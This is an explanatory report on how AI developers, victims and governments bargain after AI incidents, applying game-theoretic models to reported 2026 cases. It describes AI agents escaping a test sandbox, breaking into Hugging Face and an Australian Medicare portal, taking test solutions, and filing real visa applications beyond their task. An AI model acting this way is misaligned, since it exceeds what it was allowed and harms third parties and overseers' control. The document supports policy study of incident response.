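# Negotiation between AI developers and governments over AI incidents

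## Who bargains after an AI incident, and over what?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts in a way that its developer or user did not intend and that could cause harm. Afterwards, the company that built the system, the people or firms harmed, and at least one government usually have to settle who sees the evidence, who repairs the damage, what work the developer must stop, and which rules will apply next time. In 2026 the law settled few of these questions in advance, so the parties bargained over them, often within days and before anyone had the full facts. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has models for this kind of bargaining, but scholars built many of them to explain relations between states rather than between states and companies.

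In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its newest models could attack computer systems. It had weakened or left off the safeguards that normally stop the models from doing such work, and it ran the test in an environment without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype had reached the open internet and broken into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models took solutions to the test from Hugging Face's database.

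Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. It stopped the activity, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and announced the breach before it knew which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the attack to the authorities. OpenAI's security staff had separately noticed odd activity on their side. But according to the Reuters timeline in Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*, the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July and the two companies began to discuss it only on or around 20 July, so Hugging Face had nobody to negotiate with for about a week.

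### The parties and what each wanted

Hugging Face, the victim, began on friendly terms with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement that OpenAI printed under its own announcement. He then flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives, and on 25 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he posted two demands on X. He wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' traces, which record what its engineers asked the agents to do and each step the agents then took, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help the Hugging Face community build cyber defences. A week later, in the interview in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue argued for access to traces, mandatory disclosure of attacks by agents and legal accountability, but did not mention the $100 million.

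OpenAI had a good deal to lose. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, pointed out that a person who hacks another company commits a felony, and that the law was unclear on whether an agent counts as an extension of the company that runs it. OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and investors would be watching how it behaved. Judging by its conduct, it wanted to cooperate while telling the story at its own pace. On 28 July Hugging Face published a 23-page report, to which OpenAI had contributed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own earlier post and said that its fuller account would follow.

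The developer was based in the United States, so its home government was the US government. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the case. By October, the government's new Super Intelligence Force had told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for what is usually called AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.

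Legislators wanted new legal powers and duties, and by 23 July House members had introduced two bipartisan bills, according to Buie-Moltz's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*. The parties abroad were affected governments (those whose systems, citizens or territory an incident touches) and regulators with their own rules. Australia learned 84 days after the event that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, and the European Commission asked OpenAI and its rival Anthropic how they contain their models.

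Outside evaluators had a smaller, more awkward role. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the break-in, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to assess how the models had behaved. Such evaluators need access that only the developer can grant, but they also need the freedom to publish what they find, because an assessment the developer can edit is of little use to anyone else.

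Rival developers had conflicting interests. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described executives pressing for a fuller account. Such an account would have been useful to other laboratories, since Anthropic found three similar cases when it reviewed its own records after the news. But anything OpenAI conceded might also become the standard for its competitors.

The parties also change over time. A day after Delangue posted his demands, the chip maker Nvidia launched an industry alliance for open security tools, with Hugging Face as a founding member and OpenAI absent. In September, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $13 billion, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI reportedly runs mostly on Nvidia chips. Hugging Face, the victim of the incident, was therefore about to join one of OpenAI's main suppliers, whose business with OpenAI is worth more than a claim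 for $100 million of computing.

Hugging Face was one of many victims. Between July and October, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorized actions in training or testing, and about half of these reached an outside party. The count comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company executive who thinks the true number is over 80.

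### Control incidents, cyber incidents and misuse

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency officially defined one kind of AI incident, the "control incident", in their voluntary guidance *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set or the operator's ability to oversee it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any attacker directed the agent to take those actions. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming a control incident.

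An ordinary cyber incident targets a computer system or the information in it, whereas a control incident originates with an AI system. The July event was both a control incident at OpenAI, where the models left the test environment, and a cyber incident at Hugging Face, which they broke into. Other events are only one of the two. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications over May and August, as Hoefer recounts. The department processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems. The model had not hacked anything, but it had moved from a test into real government business, and the US government was both the home government and the affected one.

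Misuse by a person is a different case. If a criminal directs a model to attack a bank, or hides instructions in a web page that an agent later reads, the AI is following instructions from the wrong person. The agencies treat such actions as instructed and so do not regard them as the primary cause of a control incident. Misuse changes who is involved in the bargaining, because there is a culprit other than the developer, and the developer will point this out. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) uses a wider official category of incidents that includes attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so the theft of a model's files would count even though the model had done nothing.

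Arguments over these labels are partly arguments over money. Delangue called the July break-in the first autonomous agent cyberattack, while some security researchers blamed human error, in particular a failure to configure the test environment properly. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* argues that the size of the bill depends on which account is right. On its reasoning, if a machine escaped on its own, the whole field has a new problem and needs new tools, but if an engineer made a mistake, OpenAI owes an apology and not a fund. That seems right about the fund, since paying for everyone's defence does need a new danger to justify it. But carelessness usually strengthens a claim for compensation, so OpenAI had little to gain from arguing that its sandbox was badly built.

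Delangue did not consistently take one side of this argument. On CBS News he compared the agents to a dishwasher, whose owner does not check every step of the cycle, but he also said that engineers had made mistakes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the word "rogue" altogether. In a post that Common Dreams quoted, she attributed the behaviour to faulty reward functions, the scoring rules that steer a model, on a task that OpenAI had set. The October definition does not depend on which side is right, because an agent that exploits a weakness left by human error can still cause a control incident.

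### What they bargain over

Seven matters come up again and again: access to logs, notification, repair, suspension of work, audits, penalties and future rules.

Logs come first because nearly everything else depends on them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies want developers to keep tamper-resistant records that let an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, and to share timelines and transcripts with the affected party's own responders. Delangue wanted every researcher in the world to have the traces, so there is a lot of room to negotiate over who gets access.

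Notification involves deciding whom to tell and how soon, and the delay can be measured from the incident or from its detection. In July an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, which is fairly quick measured from detection. The police measured from the tip and complained of a delay of roughly two months.

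Repair covers fixing the security flaws, replacing stolen credentials and helping the victim recover. OpenAI told the vendor about the software flaws it had found, and admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives defenders fuller use of OpenAI's models for security work. The $100 million of computing would also have been a kind of repair, owed more to a community than to a company.

A suspension can cover one model, one type of test or a whole line of research. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype and accepted that stricter controls would slow its research while it fixed its systems. The conditions for restarting matter as much as the length of the suspension. Under the October guidance, a developer should verify its containment before restarting, for example by replaying the incident to check whether the new controls would have caught it. A developer might accept a pause of fixed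 length but refuse one that ends only when another party is satisfied.

The hard part of negotiating an audit is agreeing on who picks the auditor, what the auditor may examine, and who decides what the public reads. METR and Redwood Research committed to publishing the terms of their engagement and the scope of their evaluation along with their findings, which lets outsiders judge how much access the evaluators had.

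Penalties can discourage disclosure. Buie-Moltz quotes Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school. In his worst case, companies hide their weak points because they fear that a report would bring automatic punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker prefers the model of product recalls, in which firms have reasons to disclose defects that nobody else can see and face credible consequences if they fail to act. Both positions require a government to give better treatment to companies that report problems than to those it catches, and a government can promise that more easily before an incident than during one.

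Finally, the parties bargain over future rules, which matter to people who had no part in the incident. Aalok Mehta criticized the laboratories' security practices and the structures that regulate AI. *Out of Bounds* (Mehta, 2026), a commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, moves from the incident to what policymakers should do. Even voluntary rules are worth negotiating. National Law Review predicts that the October practices will become the benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably, and courts and insurers could then apply them to a company that never agreed to them.

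### Why this is crisis bargaining

Crisis bargaining is negotiation in which a party can take damaging unilateral action if there is no deal soon. Most parties to a serious AI incident can take such action. A government with the legal power can order work to stop, prosecutors can bring charges, and a victim can sue or publish what it knows. The developer can withhold its logs or publish its own account first. Each of these moves harms both the other side and the party that makes it, whereas two firms that fail to agree on a contract are usually no worse off than before they met.

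Delay is also costly. OpenAI spent 3 million hours of processor time going through more than 7 billion logs, which three infrastructure experts told Forlini was worth $4 million to $15 million. Meanwhile, its research slowed and its share sale drew nearer. OpenAI also did not know how many parties it would face. It had already found that its models had used accounts on four other services, and when reporters asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 July whether there might be more systems, he said, "There could be, yeah."

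By this standard, the talks between OpenAI and Hugging Face were a mild case. Delangue posted his demands without a deadline or a threat to sue, and he described the report to the authorities as legally required, which made it a poor threat. The home government also had little to threaten with, because its reviews covered models on their way to release and this incident happened during development. The little pressure OpenAI felt came mainly from publicity.

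### The no-deal outcome and the bargaining range

How much a party will concede in a negotiation depends on its no-deal outcome, which is what it expects to get if the talks fail. In a simple invented example, a government and a developer are negotiating only over how long the developer will suspend a line of research. The government wants a long suspension and the developer wants a short one.

If the government and the developer fail to agree, the government will order a 70-day suspension and the developer will challenge it in court. Both think the court is equally likely to uphold the order or strike it down, so both expect 35 days on average. Suppose that legal fees, delay and bad press would be as bad for the government as losing 15 days of suspension, and as bad for the developer as 15 extra days. The government then expects the equivalent of 35 − 15 = 20 days from going to court, and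 will accept any deal of at least 20. The developer expects to lose the equivalent of 35 + 15 = 50 days, and will accept any deal of at most 50. The bargaining range, which is the set of deals that every party prefers to its no-deal outcome, therefore runs from 20 to 50 days. Its width, 30 days, is the sum of the two sides' losses from going to court, so the range widens as those losses grow.

An outside option, which is an alternative that a party can take by leaving the talks, such as another supplier or market, can move the range. Suppose the developer could shift the research to another country, at a cost it considers equal to 30 days of suspension. It would prefer this to the court fight, so it would refuse any suspension longer than 30 days. The government would get no suspension at all if the developer left, so it has reason to accept almost any length. The range shifts from 20–50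 days to 0–30, which rules out a 40-day deal that both would have accepted before. If moving cost the equivalent of 60 days, the developer would stay and fight in court, and the option would not change the range.

Real talks cover more than one issue, which helps because the parties can trade things they value differently. OpenAI probably gave up little by providing access to its models. The access was worth something to Hugging Face, whose investigators had turned to an open model after commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code, as TechSpot reported. The traces were riskier to share, because a candid record of what failed and who knew about it is useful to researchers but, as Hoefer notes, could be just as useful to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. OpenAI was also still finding other affected services, so in considering the $100 million it had to think about what the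 next victim would ask for. In its updates of 28 and 29 July, OpenAI reported the access and promised a technical report and an outside assessment, but did not offer the raw traces or the money.

But a bargaining range does not guarantee a deal. Between 20 and 50 days, every day that one side gains the other loses, so both have a reason to misstate their limits. The government insists on 45 days, and the developer says it cannot survive more than 25. Neither knows the other's true limit, and if both hold out, they go to court even though both would have accepted any number of days from 20 to 50.

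Distrust can rule out every deal, even when both sides' limits are known. Suppose the government cannot check what runs inside the developer's data centres, and expects the developer to honour only half of any suspension it agrees to. A 30-day deal is then worth only 15 days to the government, which is worse for it than no deal, so it needs at least 40. Even a developer that fully intends to comply will not agree to more than 50, so only deals of 40 to 50 days are acceptable to both. If the government expects the developer to honour just a third, it needs at least 60 days, which is more than the developer will accept.

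## Why do talks fail when a deal would leave everyone better off?

The political scientist James Fearon argued that bluffing and distrust, which spoiled the deals in the suspension example, can also lead rational governments into war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) sets aside irrational leaders and domestic politics, which can cause wars too, and starts from a puzzle. War destroys lives and resources on both sides, so both would have done better to agree at the beginning on whatever settlement they reach at the end. Even if each side expected to gain from the war, one therefore still has to explain what kept them from reaching a deal without fighting.

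The same puzzle arises in AI incidents, with a ban, a prosecution or a long lawsuit in place of war. Suppose that after two years of litigation a court orders a developer to suspend a model for 60 days. The developer and the government could have agreed to that suspension in the first week and avoided two years of legal fees and bad press. The same goes for a prosecution that ends in a fine, or a ban that the government lifts once the developer accepts new safeguards. Fearon himself noted that his analysis parallels economists' work on bargaining before a trial.

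Fearon proved that a bargaining range always exists under three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that each side would win, even if they disagree about what it is. Second, neither side likes gambling, so each would accept half of what is at stake rather than toss a coin for all of it. Third, the parties can divide the disputed issue finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. Rational parties can still fail to reach a deal for three reasons: one of them has private information and a motive to misrepresent it, one of them cannot commit to keeping the deal, or the issue cannot be divided finely enough. Fearon found the last reason the least convincing.

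### A demand that risks a breakdown

Private information is something relevant that one party knows and another does not. Suppose remedies run from 0, where the developer does nothing, to 100, where it accepts everything the government wants, and the developer loses a point for every point the government gains. A legal fight would yield 60 on average and cost the government the equivalent of 10 points, so the government expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting.

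The developer would lose either 10 or 30 points from the fight itself. The developer knows which, but the government does not. A developer that would lose 10 has plenty of cash and customers who will wait, while one that would lose 30 might be about to sell shares to the public. The first expects to lose a total of 60 + 10 = 70 if it fights, so it will accept any demand up to 70. The second expects to lose 60 + 30 = 90, so it will accept any demand up to 90.

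The government makes one final demand. If it demands 70, either developer accepts, so the government gets 70 for certain. Demanding less would give points away. The low-cost developer refuses anything above 70, so if the government demands more than that, it might as well demand 90, the most the high-cost developer will accept.

The choice is therefore between 70 and 90. Let *q* be the probability, in the government's estimate, that the developer is a high-cost one. A demand of 90 brings in 90 with probability *q*, and with probability 1 − *q* it leads to a fight worth 50. On average the government gets:

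90*q* + 50(1 − *q*) = 50 + 40*q*

Demanding 90 is worth more than 70 on average when 40*q* is more than 20, so when *q* is above one half. If the government puts the chance of a high-cost developer at 60%, demanding 90 is worth 74 on average. The government will therefore demand 90 and accept a 40% risk of a breakdown, even though demanding 70 would certainly avoid one.

When the talks break down, 20 points are wasted, and the government bears the whole loss. It gets 50 when it could have had 70, while the low-cost developer loses 70 either way. If the government makes the safer demand instead, a high-cost developer gives up 70 when it would have given up 90. Economists call the 20 points it saves an information rent. Daughety and Reinganum (2014), in *Settlement and Trial*, a review of models of lawsuits, point out that such rents give the informed party its reason for secrecy.

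*Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information* (Bebchuk, 1984) applies this kind of reasoning, known as screening, to lawsuits in which only the defendant knows how likely a court is to find it liable. Defendants with weak cases accept the plaintiff's demand, and those with strong cases go to trial. If AI developers behave the same way, those that go to court will tend to have good defences or a lot of money, so a run of court victories would not show that developers are usually blameless.

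The calculation explains why some talks fail, but not which ones. With *q* at 60%, four disputes in ten break down, and the government cannot tell beforehand which ones will. *War Is in the Error Term* concludes more broadly from this kind of uncertainty that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining an individual case is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

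### Why the developer cannot simply say so

A low-cost developer could tell the government that a fight would cost the developer only 10. But a high-cost developer would say the same thing, because being believed would cut the government's demand from 90 to 70. So the government learns nothing from the statement. Fearon proved this for a similar model of bargaining between states. If announcements carry no penalty and the state making the demand doesn't choose its demand at random, it demands the same amount whatever the other state announces, and the risk of war does not change.

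To be believed, a developer has to do something that a high-cost developer would be unwilling to do. States mobilize troops or sign alliances, and a developer might similarly postpone its share sale or stake its leaders' reputations on a public refusal. In the example, the low-cost developer has no reason to do this, because it loses 70 whether or not it convinces anyone. It has more reason to try in real talks, where it can make its own offers and keep some of the 20 points that a settlement saves. Fearon also warned that a costly signal may not reduce the danger, because actions that show resolve often make a fight more likely.

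Sometimes the party making the demand has the better information. After an incident, the victim may know better than anyone how much damage it suffered. Daughety and Reinganum describe a model by Reinganum and Wilde in which the plaintiff knows its losses and demands a sum. The defendant refuses high demands more often than low ones, because if it paid every claim, victims with small losses would inflate theirs. An honest victim with large losses is therefore the most likely to be refused, and would be better off if everyone could see its losses.

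### Uncertainty about costs and about the case itself

A different procedure would have prevented the breakdown in the screening example. The government and both kinds of developer would do better with any fixed settlement between 50 and 70 than by going to court. If a statute had set the remedy at 60, with court as the only alternative, both sides would have accepted it. Fey and Ramsay proved a general version of this in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*. When states are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting, some bargaining procedures avoid war altogether, but what each side gets under them cannot depend on what it privately knows.

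A fight is much harder to avoid when the developer knows something about the strength of the case that the government does not. Suppose that a fight would cost each side 10, and that the developer's records are equally likely to be clean or damning. A court would order a remedy of 30 if they are clean and 90 if they are damning, which is still 60 on average. A developer with clean records will agree to at most 30 + 10 = 40. The government does not know what the records contain, so it expects 60 − 10 = 50 from going to court and will not settle for 40. Charging more for damning records does not help, because a developer with damning records would claim that they were clean. No voluntary arrangement can therefore rule out a fight in this example.

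Higher costs of fighting would make a settlement easier to reach. If a fight cost each side 20, the developer with clean records would agree to as much as 50, the government would need only 40, and everyone would accept a flat settlement of 45. Fey and Ramsay found more generally that when the uncertainty is about strength and the costs of war are low, every procedure based on voluntary agreement carries some risk of war. In AI incidents, the uncertainty is usually about the case, since the developer holds the logs, so it is worth bargaining separately over their disclosure.

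The two sides may also disagree about what a court would decide, even if neither has a secret. Suppose the government expects a court to order 80, the developer expects 40, and going to court would cost each side 10. The government then wants at least 70 and the developer will pay at most 50, so no settlement satisfies both. Fearon did not count this as a fully rational explanation, because rational people with the same facts should reach the same estimate. But he thought that differing judgements of the same facts might matter more in practice than military secrets. That seems likely for AI incidents too, because the law on what agents do is still unsettled.

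### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

In the examples so far, both sides knew that some deal would be better than a fight. But the two sides often do not know whether any deal is worth making. Suppose a developer's home government has no legal power to stop a line of research and wants to pay the developer to pause it for six months. They may not know whether the pause is worth more to the government than it would cost the developer.

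*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies this problem with a seller who owns one object and a buyer who might want it. It proves that no bargaining rules can guarantee that the two will trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

The theorem holds under these conditions:

- Each side knows its own value and regards the other's as a random draw, independent of its own, from a continuous range in which every value is possible.
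- The two ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a trade is worthwhile.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, which means that they care only about their average gain.
- Either side can stay out if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts money in.

Bluffing makes it hard to reach a deal. The seller gains by overstating what the good is worth to it, and the buyer gains by understating what it would be worth to have. Paying both to be honest would take more money than the trades produce.

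Suppose the government's value for a pause and the developer's cost of pausing are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The best possible rules then produce a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. Under one such set of rules, both sides name a price at the same time, and if the government's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A developer whose cost is 40 then asks for about 52, and a government that values the pause at 60 offers about 48, so they make no deal even though the pause is worth 20 more than it costs. On these assumptions, about 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but they are the least valuable ones and account for only about 16% of the possible gain.

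Bargaining under uncertainty can still succeed in cases the theorem does not cover. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, so a fixed price of 2 brings about every worthwhile trade. The screening example also falls outside the theorem, since the developer has only two possible costs and everyone knows that a fight is wasteful. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that a party's value for the object does not depend on how much money it has, and found that efficient trade is possible if the parties' private information does not affect their preferences too strongly.

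Private information is also a poor explanation for long disputes. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, noted that after a few years of civil war the fighters usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well, but keep fighting. Learning more can even bring a war closer. In 1939 Britain became less willing to grant what Hitler wanted as it grew surer of what that was. If a developer and a government are still in court a year after all the evidence came out, private information is probably not the reason.

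### Promises that will not hold

Talks can fail because one party would later gain by breaking the deal and nothing binds it to comply. This is called a commitment problem. Powell traced several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. A developer whose systems are quickly becoming stronger can cause such a shift.

Suppose that control over how a developer trains and uses its strongest models is worth 100 this year and another 100 next year, and that the government and the developer can share it. A fight this year would destroy a fifth of the total value, leaving 160, and give the winner control for both years. The government would have a 90% chance of winning this year's fight, so it expects 144 from fighting and the developer expects 16. Both would prefer a deal that gave the government 75 a year, because over the two years the government would get 150 and the developer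 50.

By next year, however, the government will depend on the developer's models for much of its own work, and the developer would have a 90% chance of winning a fight. That fight would leave 80 of the second year's 100 points, of which the developer would expect 72. Whatever it signed a year earlier, the developer will not settle for less than 72, so the government can count on at most 28. Even if the developer gives up all 100 points this year, the government gets only 128 in total, which is less than the 144 it expects from fighting now, so it fights now. The developer can then expect only 16 points when it could have had 50, even though neither side bluffed or lacked information.

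The amount the developer can secure by fighting rises by 56 points, from 16 to 72, while avoiding a fight saves only 40. Powell showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the saving. A slower shift would make a deal possible. If the developer's chance of winning rose only to 60%, it could secure 48 next year and the government could count on 52. The developer could then credibly offer up to 100 + 52 = 152, which is better for the government than fighting.

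This makes AI developers difficult negotiating partners. Power between states usually shifts over years of economic growth, but a developer can release a much stronger model within months. Courts can enforce a promise to pay money or to keep a model switched off until a certain date, but they are less able to enforce a promise to use future systems with restraint when nobody outside the company can see how it uses them. As a solution, Fearon suggested that the rising side give away some of its new strength in advance. For instance, a developer could help the government qualify a second supplier so that it doesn't come to depend on the developer.

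Governments also have a commitment problem. Powell writes that bargainers cannot always commit to how they will divide benefits in the future, and one reason he gives is that one Congress cannot bind another. An agency may sincerely promise leniency to a developer that admits everything, but an independent prosecutor or the next administration may disagree after the developer has made an admission it cannot take back.

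In the screening example, the government will settle for no less than 50. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a later prosecutor will add another 60. The officials at the table gain nothing from that extra penalty, so they have no reason to accept less than 50 to make up for it. Even the smallest settlement would then cost the developer 50 + 24 = 74 on average, and a low-cost developer would rather go to court and lose 70.

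Talks can fail because a concession would itself shift power to the other side. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, a main reason was that the Finns expected Stalin to use the islands to press them for more. A developer might refuse to give a government the means to shut down its models for the same reason, even if it could accept this particular government having them. Powell describes a model in which the parties never fight as long as each concession shifts power only slightly, but may fight when a single concession shifts a lot of power at once. By that logic, a developer might let a government shut down one model in one data centre, and extend that power only if the government uses it as agreed.

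An advantage to moving first creates another commitment problem. Suppose a government that seizes the developer's servers without warning can expect a remedy of 75 instead of 60, and a developer that gets to court first can hold the remedy down to 45. If a fight costs each side 10, the government needs at least 75 − 10 = 65 to hold back, while the developer will accept at most 45 + 10 = 55. Both would still prefer some deals to a fight, because only one of them can move first, but neither can trust the other to wait. Fearon doubted that this often causes wars by itself. More plausibly, it narrows the range of workable deals and makes the other problems harder to solve.

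### Is stopping a model all or nothing?

A government that wants a model stopped and a developer that wants it running may still be able to bargain, even though the model must either run or not. Fearon argues that most disputes have several dimensions, and that the parties can usually pay each other or bring in other issues. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently did with construction contracts. When an issue seems indivisible, Fearon suspects that the cause is usually domestic politics. Before the Franco-Prussian War, two princes could in principle have taken turns on the Spanish throne, but no public would have accepted it.

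Negotiators can compromise more easily over stopping a model than over who takes a throne. The developer can withdraw the model from some users, disable some of its abilities, or run it only for supervised testing until it passes a check. It can also pay for the victim's repairs in return for a shorter stop. OpenAI's own stop in July covered one prototype but not the rest of its research.

Some measures are hard to divide. A developer cannot half-delete a model, and once it has let the public download one, no agreement will bring back the copies. Payments can also be hard to defend to voters if a government takes them in exchange for letting a dangerous model run. Officials who believe that any further use of the model could cause a catastrophe will not accept a shorter stop for any amount of money.

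Powell went further than Fearon and argued that even a truly indivisible issue leaves a bargaining range. Suppose the only possible outcomes are a permanent stop, worth 100, and no stop, and a court would order the stop with a probability of 60%. The two sides could instead go to an arbitrator who is just as likely to order it. If arbitration cost nothing, the government would expect to gain 60 instead of the 50 it would expect from going to court, and the developer would expect to lose 60 instead of 70 or 90.

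If they go to court anyway, it must be because one of them would not accept the arbitrator's decision, which is a commitment problem again. The argument is sound, but that commitment is hard to make when the dispute is about safety. A government that loses the arbitration will still have officials who think the model is dangerous, and it may still have the legal power to stop it. The developer knows this when deciding whether to agree to arbitration.

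## What happens when the developer holds the evidence?

In the bargaining examples so far, the developer could only talk about what it knew, and the government had good reason to ignore what it said. But a developer can show its logs. In the earlier example, a court would order a remedy of 30 if the developer's records were clean and 90 if they were damning. A developer that can prove its records are clean will do so, and with legal costs of 10 on each side, the two can then settle for anything from 20 to 40 without going to court. A developer that shows nothing must have damning records, and it can also settle without going to court, for 80 to 100.

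In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. OpenAI found out in August, and the government learned of it in September. Economists' models of when a firm will voluntarily disclose bad news help interpret OpenAI's silence.

### When silence is a confession

In 1981, Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) studied sellers who know how good their product is and can prove it. They found that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who keeps quiet, so sellers reveal everything.

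The same reasoning applies to an AI incident. Suppose an AI agent has entered a government system and done harm of 0, 50 or 100, each equally likely. Everyone knows the developer has complete logs and could publish them at no cost. The government demands a remedy equal to the harm it thinks the agent did.

If no developer published its logs, the government would assume the average harm, 50. A developer whose agent did no harm would then rather publish and pay nothing. Once such developers publish, only those with harm of 50 or 100 are still silent, so the government assumes 75. Developers with harm of 50 now do better to publish too. Only developers with harm of 100 are then still silent, so the government assumes 100. Silence no longer saves them anything, even though no law requires disclosure.

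The argument holds only if the developer knows what happened, the government knows that the developer knows, and the logs are conclusive. The last condition often fails, because it is much easier to prove that an agent read a certain file than to prove that it read nothing else.

### When the developer may not have noticed

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that everyone knows the firm is informed. A firm with bad news can then conceal it by staying silent, because outsiders know that a silent firm might have no information.

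Suppose the harm is still 0, 50 or 100, but the developer finds out about it only with probability one half. A developer that has noticed nothing cannot prove that it has noticed nothing. Suppose also that the only developers to hide what they know are those that know of a harm of 100. Half the time, the government hears nothing because the developer noticed nothing, and the harm then averages 50. One time in six (half of one third), it hears nothing because the developer is hiding a harm of 100. The average harm when a developer is silent is therefore:

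(1/2 × 50 + 1/6 × 100) ÷ (1/2 + 1/6) = 62.5

A developer that knows of a harm of 100 keeps quiet, because it then pays 62.5 and saves 37.5. A developer that knows of a harm of 50 publishes, because it would pay 12.5 more by keeping quiet. A developer that knows there was no harm also publishes. No developer has a reason to change its behaviour, so the worst cases stay hidden. The developers that noticed nothing bear the cost, because they pay 62.5 for harm that averages 50.

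Better monitoring makes hiding incidents less attractive. If developers notice 90% of incidents, the average harm in cases where they stay silent rises to 87.5, and the developer with the worst case saves only 12.5 by staying silent. A government can therefore gain from learning how well a developer monitors its agents, even if it never sees the logs.

The example also assumes that the government already suspects something, but most governments have little reason to think a particular company's agents have been inside their systems. Suppose the harm is 0 in 98 cases out of 100, 50 in one and 100 in the other. Even if every developer that knows it did no harm says so and all the others keep quiet, the average harm among the silent developers is only about 3. A developer that knows of a harm of 50 now saves 47 by hiding it. So where the government has little reason for suspicion, developers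 hide moderately bad news too.

### Lower penalties for developers that report

A government can also encourage developers to report incidents by fining them less when they do. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how to calculate the reduction. Suppose the fine for a hidden incident is $100 million and the government detects one hidden incident in five. A developer that hides an incident then pays $20 million on average. If the fine for a reported incident is $19 million, the developer reports. It still has almost as much reason to prevent incidents, because each one costs it $19 million instead of $20 million. The government also no longer has to look for the developers that report.

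The discount for reporting an incident depends on how likely the government is to discover it without the developer's help. If the only traces are in the developer's own logs, the chance might be one in fifty. With a $100 million fine for hiding an incident, a developer that hides one would then pay $2 million on average, and any developer facing a higher fine for reporting will keep quiet. To fine developers more than that and still have them report, the government has to raise the fine for hiding or get better at detecting incidents.

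A developer also has to know about an incident before it can report one. If the fine is $19 million for a reported incident and $20 million for an unreported one, finding and reporting an incident saves the developer $1 million, which would have covered only a fraction of the cost of OpenAI's log search after the Hugging Face break-in. To get developers to look for incidents, a government would have to either penalize poor monitoring separately or cut the fine for reported incidents much further, which would weaken the incentive to prevent them.

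### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test in which an agent without the usual safeguards of its public models had to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, shows that the agent first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, between four and five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time. An Associated Press report in ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), dates the intrusion to 18 July, but the government's records confirm the June date.

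The agent found a way to run commands on the portal's server through its public page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The portal held totals on health spending and drug subsidies, and neither OpenAI nor the government found any sign that the agent had reached patients' records. OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian government sites. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, said this activity appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

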